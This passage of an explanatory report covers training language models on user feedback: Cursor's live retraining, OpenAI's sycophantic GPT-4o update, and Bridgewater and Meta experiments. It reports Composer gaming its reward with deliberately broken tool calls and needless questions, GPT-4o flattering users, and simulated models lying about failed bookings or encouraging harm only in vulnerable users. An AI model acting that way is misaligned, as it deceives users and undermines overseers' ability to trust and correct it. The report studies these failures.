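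Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps. They took answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements, either from the original request alone or with the complaint as well. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the replacements. MT-Bench contains 80 short questions, and WildBench contains longer and more complex requests. These are the results with 20,000 conversations from WildChat:

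| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on short questions, but on complex ones it did worst of the three training methods. Liu and colleagues suggest as one explanation that WildBench's requests already give clear instructions, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those instructions less closely. They did not test this explanation, but it resembles what Jeong and colleagues found with clinical notes.

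The training data were also noisy. In conversations that people had labeled in full, the automatic detector found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it marked as feedback was something else. Better detection might have made the complaints more useful.

These results don't directly contradict Kleine Buening's, because his team used newer models and adjusted the probabilities of existing answers instead of training on rewritten ones. But the smaller Qwen3 model's decline on hard prompts fits the pattern. A request for a long memo with many stated requirements is also more like a WildBench request than like a short question.

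Praise causes problems too. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a model for answering requests it should have refused.

### Thanks for work that failed

Errors in interpreting users' replies can build up when a model keeps learning from those users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated this process 127 times over periods of up to a year. In most of the runs, a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store. Each night it trained on the attempts that seemed to have gone well.

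Selecting those attempts by their true outcome raised the average score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week, and it stayed there. When the model judged its own work instead, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Letting the model also see the user's reply did not prevent the decline, and those runs averaged 5 after a year.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to score the replies. One version scored politeness as approval. A simulated shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left after the model being trained had bought nothing, and the scoring model gave this reply the top score. Three of the five runs that used this version collapsed after the first night, when they had trained on one to three such failures.

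An improved reader first checked whether the reply was a clear verdict on the result. Four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few of the attempts they trained on were failures, but they got only about two new attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the runs that used true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of new attempts caused the decline.

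The experiment is very different from memo writing. The model mostly learned to complete a purchase. It bought something on 19% of test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes, but the products didn't match the requests any better. The users were also simulated, and the improved reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the polite message that the earlier version had misread.

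In another experiment, more relevant to office work, the model handled customer service for simulated customers who couldn't see whether it had updated the database correctly. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on those conversations fell from 25% to 2% on airline tasks, while training on true outcomes raised its score from 28% to 35%. Even with true outcomes, the overall score fell from 23% to 13%.

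The memo's client is often in the same position as those customers. If a wrong market figure looks plausible, the client will sincerely thank the model and may discover the error only when the bank checks the figure. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines users' replies with a verified final outcome, and gets most of its improvement on telecom tasks, where the replies are especially informative. For a memo, the bank's later objections may be the closest substitute for a verified outcome.

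### People who never reply

All of these methods depend on the user sending a follow-up message. Kleine Buening's team had to leave out about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 WildFeedback conversations because they ended after a single answer. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't make up for the missing replies, because only 1–3% of users click them, according to figures cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026).

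Users who respond aren't typical. Shi and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5,447, and they warn that their data probably underrepresent satisfied users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes weighting feedback by how common each type of task is. Suppose a model writes 900 emails and 100 memos, and users rate ten of each. If nine of the email ratings and three of the memo ratings are positive, the raw approval rate is 60%. Weighting each rate by that task's share of the total gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%.

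That correction assumes that unhappy memo clients are no more likely to respond than happy ones. If they are more likely to respond, the 30% is too low, and weighting can't fix it.

Treating silence as a complaint would also be wrong. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about users who don't copy text from an answer. People often copy a useful factual answer into a document, but rarely copy a casual conversation, even one they enjoyed.

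Rewarding a model whenever users reply has side effects. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that choosing chatbot responses likely to lead to longer conversations could improve overall ratings but also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. A model trained this way to write memos could learn to leave out information the client needs, such as tariffs, so that the client has to reply and ask for it.

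When the client's next message is about something else, most of these methods get little or no training signal from it. Kleine Buening's method sometimes makes the old answer slightly more likely, as if changing the subject were mild approval. The chat log would look the same whether the client sent the memo to the bank or gave up on it and hired a consultant.

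## Live user behaviour as reward: Cursor's Composer and OpenAI's GPT-4o

A chat log ends when the client stops typing, but some software can also record what happens to the work afterwards. Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, can detect whether a programmer keeps the code its model wrote, rewrites it or comes back with an error message. Its maker uses these reactions to retrain the model several times a day. In April 2025, OpenAI used a cruder signal, ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as part of the reward for an update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering people.

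### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a small model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor gets a lot of feedback on its suggestions.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer has a probability p of accepting, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

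0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model does best by showing nothing when a suggestion's chance of success is below that. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement in the acceptance rate came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Cursor wanted this, but it means an acceptance rate can rise a lot without the model writing better code.

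### Five hours from reaction to new model

Composer does longer jobs, such as reading a project's files, running commands and changing several files at once. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains it. The editor records how users respond to the current version. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts them into rewards and uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it and starts recording again. The cycle takes about five hours.

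Live user behaviour is attractive as a reward mainly because Cursor doesn't have to simulate the programmer, which is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer. Gröner and Chiou's experiment with edited summaries is one example of how simulated people can mislead.

The speed matters because of how the update works. Its basic rule is

gradient of average reward = average of [r · gradient of log π(a | s)]

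Here s is the situation (the request and the code so far), a is what the model did, r is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action. The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights. The average has to be over actions taken by the current model, not an earlier version.

Suppose programmers complain that Composer puts too many comments in its code, and one update cuts them to a sensible number. If the next update still used reactions to the old version, it would penalize comments again, and after a few more rounds the model might write none. Jackson and colleagues give such overshooting as one reason to avoid old data. They say that even fresh data is noisy enough to require large batches.

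Cursor compared the retrained Composer 1.5 with the earlier version in a live test. Edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

The persistence rate can also rise when the model does less. Suppose Composer makes 80 edits for easy requests, of which users keep 90%, and 20 for hard requests, of which they keep 40%. Users keep 80 of the 100 edits. If Composer stops attempting the hard requests, the rate rises from 80% to 90%, but users keep only 72 edits. In practice, Composer did learn to avoid hard work, in two ways.

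### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending instructions called tool calls. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

Training can encourage broken calls even if those examples are discarded and have no direct effect on the model, because when failed attempts become less likely, something else has to become more likely. Suppose that on a hard request the model makes a proper attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. If penalties halve the weight of proper attempts relative to broken calls, the share of broken calls rises to 0.10 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 18%.

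Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. A company training a model on documents could easily make the same mistake by dropping every job in which the file failed to open. The model could then end up producing unreadable files whenever the market data are hard to find.

The other hack was subtler. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, which looked like good behavior because questions are often the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues say that editing drops sharply if nobody corrects this incentive.

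They blame a quirk in the reward that kept the incentive from ever reversing, but they don't publish the formula. A rule with penalties and no rewards would have this effect. The table compares Tab's simplified reward with an invented rule of this kind, under which an edit the user undoes scores −1 and an edit the user keeps or a question scores 0.

| Chance that the user keeps the code | Penalties only: edit | Penalties only: ask | Tab's rule: suggest | Tab's rule: show nothing |
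|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.90 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.10 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

Under Tab's rule, making a suggestion is better once its chance of success passes 25%. If the reward only penalizes failed edits, asking a question is better unless the edit is certain to succeed, so training keeps pushing the model toward questions. Reversing the incentive requires either rewarding a kept edit more than a question or penalizing unnecessary questions. Cursor says only that it changed the reward to stabilize the behavior.

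### Whether users catch the cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people with work to finish are less tolerant of cheating, so each attempted hack works something like a bug report.

Simulations may encourage their own kinds of cheating. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and try tricks there to get a better reward. Training on real work avoids that problem.

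But users don't seem to have caught either of Cursor's two hacks. Cursor discarded the interactions with broken calls, so users' annoyance at those calls couldn't lower the reward. Cursor caught the excess questions through monitoring.

Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled code to reconstruct part of an outside library. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find and diagnose both cases.

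Real users probably discourage some cheating, since code that crashes is likely to draw a complaint. That only works if users notice the fault and their reaction counts toward the reward. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. This is correct, but in a reward hack, the reward doesn't capture what users want.

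### Later versions of Composer

Live user reactions are only part of Cursor's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, where the model was rewarded for correct, concise code and also for style and communication. The engineers watched for bad habits that the model developed, such as leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and occasionally added rewards to correct them.

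A coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end gives little information about one mistake in the middle. For Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed this with targeted textual feedback, which inserts a short hint at the point where the model could have done better. If the model called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. Cursor calculates the model's token probabilities with the hint in place, then trains the model to move toward those probabilities when the hint is absent.

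Suppose the hint lowers the probability of calling the missing tool from 0.60 to 0.05 and raises the probability of calling a valid one from 0.20 to 0.80. The update moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward 0.05 and 0.80, for that turn only. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole session.

This is close to what Kleine Buening and colleagues did with users' complaints, except that Cursor writes the hint itself.

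Cursor's later announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), presents a model for finance, legal work and other computer tasks as well as code. Cursor trained it jointly with SpaceXAI, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data, and became part of SpaceX that August. The announcement doesn't mention live retraining, and engineers specified how to verify each solution in the reinforcement learning tasks. Grok 4.5 is therefore not yet evidence that users' reactions can teach a model to write good memos.

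### From code to memos

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor compares versions of the software around its models. One measure is the Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A word processor could measure how much of a model's text remains in a document in the same way. For another measure, a language model reads the user's response to the agent's work. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting in an error report as a reliable sign of failure.

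Both measures would be less reliable for a memo. Faulty code often fails when somebody runs it, so a programmer who moves on has probably had some evidence that it works. A false market figure produces no error message and can stay in a memo for months because nobody checks it, while someone may delete an accurate paragraph because the client has changed its plans.

There would also be far less data. Suppose users keep 80% of a model's edits and an update raises this to 81.8%, a relative gain of 2.28%. An experiment would need about 7,500 edits from each version to detect that gain by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). A consulting firm that wrote 200 memos a week and counted one accept-or-reject decision per memo would need about 75 weeks to collect that many decisions for both versions.

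RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's training of Tab with open software. The team modified a code editor to report accepted and rejected suggestions but didn't have enough users, so it had the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 score the suggestions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 after training on these scores rather than on user feedback.

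A firm could also train a model to predict users' satisfaction, as Peng and colleagues did with chat replies. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) propose using such a model to compare coding agents more efficiently. The predictions would still depend on what users noticed when they gave feedback.

Users usually react to Composer's work within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Tasks are already getting longer, and Cursor weighted the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.7 toward problems that take many hours. A memo is also a complete result, but the client often can't tell whether its advice is sound.

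### The GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up is an even weaker test of the work, because the user doesn't have to keep or use the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how these clicks contributed to a failed update of GPT-4o. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it pleased people at the expense of honesty. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

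OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the client asks whether its plan for Vietnam is sound. The model can give a candid answer, which scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval, or a flattering one, which scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer earns 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3w.

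| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.755 | 0.645 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.45 | 0.665 | 0.735 |

If three separate changes each added 0.15 to the weight on approval, the candid answer would still score higher after any one or two of them, but all three together would make the model learn to flatter. This matches OpenAI's explanation that changes that looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem when combined. But OpenAI called that an early assessment, and it didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much that signal contributed.

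OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the trial measured things like thumbs-up rates, so it partly repeated the measure the model had just been trained to raise. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided that the users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' doubts.

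The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each conversation. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes cover release decisions as well as training. Under these rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the update.

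In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. For the memo, that could mean asking the client for a rating after the bank's review instead of right after the first reading. By then, the client would have a better reason to mark down a memo that had merely praised the client's plan. But such ratings would arrive slowly, and some clients would never give one.

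### Learning whom to flatter

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulations how much worse the effects of training on user approval could get. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using them as positive or negative examples, and repeated the process over several rounds.

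| What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
| A booking, when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight | Say the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Views on a political question | Agree, even with extreme opinions |

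The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The booking experiment most resembles office work because the simulated users, like the customers in Kongsilp's experiment, couldn't see that the task had failed.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers, which is unrealistic because many people seeking emotional support would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions in which most users rewarded good advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while advising everyone else appropriately. It could still do so when the background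 information didn't describe the minority as gullible.

Even such a small group can affect what the model learns. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the kind of answer they like and 0 for the other kind. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98 points, while one that can tell the groups apart and gives each the answer it likes averages 1.00. The whole difference of 0.02 comes from conversations with the minority, where encouragement scores 1 and good advice scores 0. The model gets a strong signal in each of those conversations, so their rarity may slow the learning without preventing it.

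Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed safety examples into the training data, but this wasn't very effective even when those examples made up 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the model switched to a form of deception that is harder to detect. Instead of falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, it discouraged users from booking at all.

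Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could therefore miss a model that flatters only some people. Two percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be 10 million people.

The study's main weakness is that none of its users were real. Williams and colleagues point to another 2024 study, with human evaluators, in which training on people's judgments led models to mislead them about factual and programming questions. GPT-4o, a widely used product, later became sycophantic after OpenAI added user approval to the reward for an update. Neither of OpenAI's reports says the model singled out vulnerable users, though OpenAI found that memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

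Personalization could make that kind of targeting easier. OpenAI planned to let users choose among several personalities, which is fairly safe because people know what they have chosen. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer that learn from one organization's reactions. If a consulting firm trained a model on one partner's approvals, the model could learn that the partner likes the recommendation in the first line, and also that the partner never questions a market estimate that supports the deal.

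## Experts who recognise good work but cannot define it

A consulting partner may know within a minute that a memo is weak and still be unable to explain why. If the partner never writes comments, a developer can't infer criteria from them. Two projects from 2026 tried to train models on this kind of judgment. The hedge fund Bridgewater used its investors' decisions about individual documents, and Meta used finished writing by experts.

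### Deciding what an investor should read

In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how Bridgewater's AI group, AIA Labs, worked with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab to filter the documents that reach investors. Three of the six tasks they chose are about relevance: whether an article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. The other three involve separating boilerplate from original content.

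Investors find these decisions trivial but struggle to explain them. They considered an article about Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant to US markets, and one about new tariffs on China highly relevant. Both articles mix geopolitics and finance, so a rule based on topic would treat them alike. Bridgewater is used to writing down its thinking, and its *AIA Labs* describes a large collection of explicit reasoning about how markets behave, but that collection evidently didn't cover these small decisions.

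Su and colleagues first gave leading models a prompt that only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some tasks. For instance, they split "relevant" into interesting and uninteresting, because something like a small company's stock market listing is relevant to finance but rarely interests someone who invests based on the direction of whole economies.

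| Model | Accuracy with a brief prompt | Accuracy with experts' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

The instructions added between 24 and 32 points, so the experts could put much of their judgment into words. But automatic methods for improving the prompts added nothing more, and no model reached 80%, the accuracy investors expect from a system they would trust every day.

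### Correcting the labels

To train its own model, Bridgewater bought labeled documents from vendors whose workers weren't investment experts. A model trained on these labels did poorly, and its reasoning showed that many of them were wrong.

To avoid the expense of having investors check every document, the team tested the trained model on the same documents it had learned from and sent investors only those where its answer differed from the label. If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong.

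Showing investors only the labels the model disagrees with catches scattered mistakes better than consistent ones. Suppose the vendors' workers mislabel 120 of 1,000 articles through carelessness and another 80 because they always mark small stock market listings as interesting. The model can easily learn that pattern, so it will agree with those 80 labels and the investors will never see them. Su and colleagues measured accuracy against investors' judgments on separate documents, so mistakes like these would at least lower the final score.

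Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* found that training models on wrong answers to mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 9% compared with training on correct ones. Earlier research had suggested that models could learn almost as well from answers that were all wrong, but 16% of those answers turned out to be right, and the Bridgewater team removed them before making its comparison. Mathematicians can prove that an answer is wrong, but the investors' opinion is the only standard for whether an article is interesting.

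### Training on the investors' answers

Once the documents have trusted labels based on the investors' decisions, a program can check the model's answers against those labels, and training no longer needs a judge. This works because each answer is a category or a position in a document. It would not work for the memo on selling water filters in Vietnam, which has no answer that short.

Bridgewater trained the open model Qwen3-235B with GRPO, the algorithm that Gunjal's team used with rubrics. Accuracy rose a lot but stayed below 80%, so Bridgewater made three changes:

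- It took a batch of examples from each task in turn instead of mixing tasks within a batch. Accuracy was 12.1% higher than with mixed batches.
- It replaced the formula that converts rewards into updates with one called CISPO, which limits the weight of any one token in an update. This gave a gain of 10.1%.
- It penalized the model for drifting away from a "teacher", which was the best earlier version of the model itself. Every 20 steps, the current version became the new teacher if it had set a record on validation documents. This worked 3.1% better than keeping the original model as the teacher.

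The final model labeled 84.7% of documents correctly, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model, and cost 13.8 times less to run. The first two changes each improved accuracy by more than this 6.5-point lead, so good labels alone would probably not have been enough to beat the frontier models.

Both companies benefit from this result. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service Bridgewater used to train the model, and Fortune (2024) reported on a $2 billion Bridgewater fund that uses machine learning to make investment decisions. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the companies ran the comparison themselves.

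A more serious problem is that Bridgewater doesn't say how many investors supplied labels or how often they agreed. The model is about as good as a second investor if two investors agree on 85% of documents, but far worse than one if they agree on 98%.

### Judges that prefer the machine's version

Meta's researchers wanted to get rid of "AI slop", the fluent but poor writing that models often produce. They announced their method in September 2026, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) described it in full in October.

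In one experiment, researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from a published computer science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. When asked which version was better, the judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When they used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had generated for the paper, the model's section scored higher every time.

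The rubrics listed claims, methods and results that the section should convey. A replacement that fitted the whole paper into its introduction therefore scored well, while an author who had saved the details for later lost points. Meta limited the length of the replacements, so length doesn't fully explain the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found that medical rubrics had a similar bias toward answers that include more.

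### Rubrics that favor the expert

Li and colleagues looked for rubrics that would score the human original above the machine version. They started with general instructions for writing a rubric for any paper. One model followed the instructions to write rubrics for particular sections, and a judge used these to score both versions. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, then received the scores, with the worst failures first, and rewrote the instructions to widen the gap in favor of the human version. It repeated this seven times.

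The team used 32 sections from eight papers for this and checked the results on 20 sections from five others. In the second group, the average score for the experts' sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, while the average for the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. Most of the reversal therefore came from lower scores for the model.

Under the best instructions, keeping each section to its own purpose mattered most, and leaving things out counted as a sign of good judgment. An abstract may not give exact results, and mentioning the paper's own method in a related-work section is "an immediate critical failure". Li and colleagues' own related-work section names their method several times. Comparing a new method with earlier ones is normal there, so this rule may reflect the habits of a few papers more than good writing in general.

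*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, suggests which judgments ordinary rubrics can capture. Its rubrics matched all 41 expert verdicts on whether a paper had followed the requested direction. They covered nearly all the major weaknesses experts found, though the automated verdicts agreed with the experts on only about 80% of those. Agreement was lower still on scientific merit. One expert complained that a paper didn't tell a story, which is hard to turn into a criterion. Meta's method tries to learn such qualities from examples.

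### What the training achieved

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B in two rounds. Before each round, they learned a new rubric by comparing human-written sections with the current model's. They kept a third rubric for testing. GPT-5.6 graded the results, and the team scaled the grades so that the human originals score 10.

| Writer | First rubric | Second rubric | Third rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
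| Human authors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The ranking uses each writer's lowest score, which puts the trained model first at 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.4. But the second rubric's only purpose was to rank the humans above the models, and it failed with this judge, which scored most of the models higher.

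After the first round of training, the model's score on the second rubric had fallen from 10.4 to 7.0, and the second round only brought it back to where it started. A company that learned only one rubric would not have noticed the decline.

The team also ran one round of training on continuing stories from public-domain books and another on writing sections of high-quality Wikipedia articles. For stories, it used novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners to learn the rubric and to test the model, but trained the model on other books. The story score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than every other model's. The Wikipedia score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute the low Wikipedia score partly to a weak judge in training. They also chose less popular articles, so a small model may not have known the facts.

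Training changed the model's style in a way the story score does not show. The novelists' sentences averaged 17 words, while the model's averaged 13 before training and 27 afterwards. Li and colleagues then added a reward that a program calculates from 12 features of the text, such as sentence length and punctuation. A feature gets full marks if it is close to its value in the author's own passage, and fewer the further away it is. With this reward the average fell to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the judge apparently gave no credit for getting closer to the author's rhythm.

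### Thirty-eight human judgments

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X that the team had solved the AI slop problem, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence for this claim is 38 blind comparisons, all made by the researchers. In 18, they judged sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model's version 16 times. In the other 20, they judged stories and preferred the trained model's version 19 times.

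Every comparison was between the trained model and its untrained version. The results suggest that training helped, but nobody compared the trained model's writing with the originals. The researchers also knew what the training rewarded, so they may have been able to guess which version was which.

People also did not check the assumption that the original sections were better than the machine-written ones. For papers, a model even chose the experts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rated 400 papers for writing quality, and the 13 highest-rated papers supplied the examples for learning the rubrics. The novels and Wikipedia articles are safer examples because prize juries and human editors had selected them.

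Other studies with human readers give mixed support to the assumption. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), readers ranked several versions of a paragraph and put the one edited by a professional writer first 65% of the time, but they agreed with each other only moderately.

Readers don't always prefer experts' writing to AI's. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 trained writers and 131 ordinary readers compared human and AI passages without being told which was which. The paper concludes that AI can reach expert level after training on high-quality books. In one comparison in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), three expert readers all preferred a trained model's imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte to a human writer's. These models learned directly from the books, without a rubric, so a company with plenty of good examples may not need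 one.

### When the expert is wrong or the work is new

Bridgewater's method assumes that an investor is right about each document. A single wrong label does little damage, and another investor can check it quickly. Later events can also provide a check. If investors say a central bank document signals higher interest rates, anyone can see afterwards whether rates rose. Su and colleagues didn't compare the labels with later events, or test whether reading the selected documents led to better investments.

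Meta's method depends on the finished document being better overall than the model's version, but it can't identify which of the document's hundreds of decisions made it better. Suppose a consulting firm uses its best old memos as examples, and one leaves out Vietnam's largest distributor because the client had fallen out with it. If the model's version includes the distributor, a rubric that must score the old memo higher could reward leaving out distributors.

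Both methods also have trouble when good work stops resembling past work. If the dispute over Greenland led to new tariffs, Bridgewater's model might keep filtering out articles about it until investors relabeled some, which is a fairly easy fix.

The problem is worse with finished work. Suppose the model recommends licensing the filter design to a Vietnamese manufacturer, and this advice is better than anything in the old memos. The next round of rubric learning will still search for criteria that rank the old memo higher, and may find one that penalizes licensing. Meta's procedure ends when it can no longer find a gap between the model and the experts, which makes sense only while the experts are better.

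In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) propose going back to the experts during training. They train a model against a proxy reward until further training starts to do harm, then collect written feedback from experts on a small number of new outputs and use it to update the proxy. For example, a partner who would never have thought of licensing could still recognize it as a good idea on seeing it in a draft.

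## Recording people at their computers

Investors who label documents and partners who comment on drafts have to stop their own work to do it. In April 2026, Meta started collecting training data from its employees without asking them for extra work, by installing software that recorded what its US staff typed and clicked on their work computers. Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) quotes an internal memo telling employees they could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work".

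### What Meta recorded

The software, called the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta said it wanted to improve its models at tasks they still struggled with, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. In a separate memo, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a larger aim in which agents would do most of the work, employees would direct and review them, and the agents would learn from where employees had felt the need to step in. Meta said it wouldn't use the recordings to assess anyone's performance. When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a company laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

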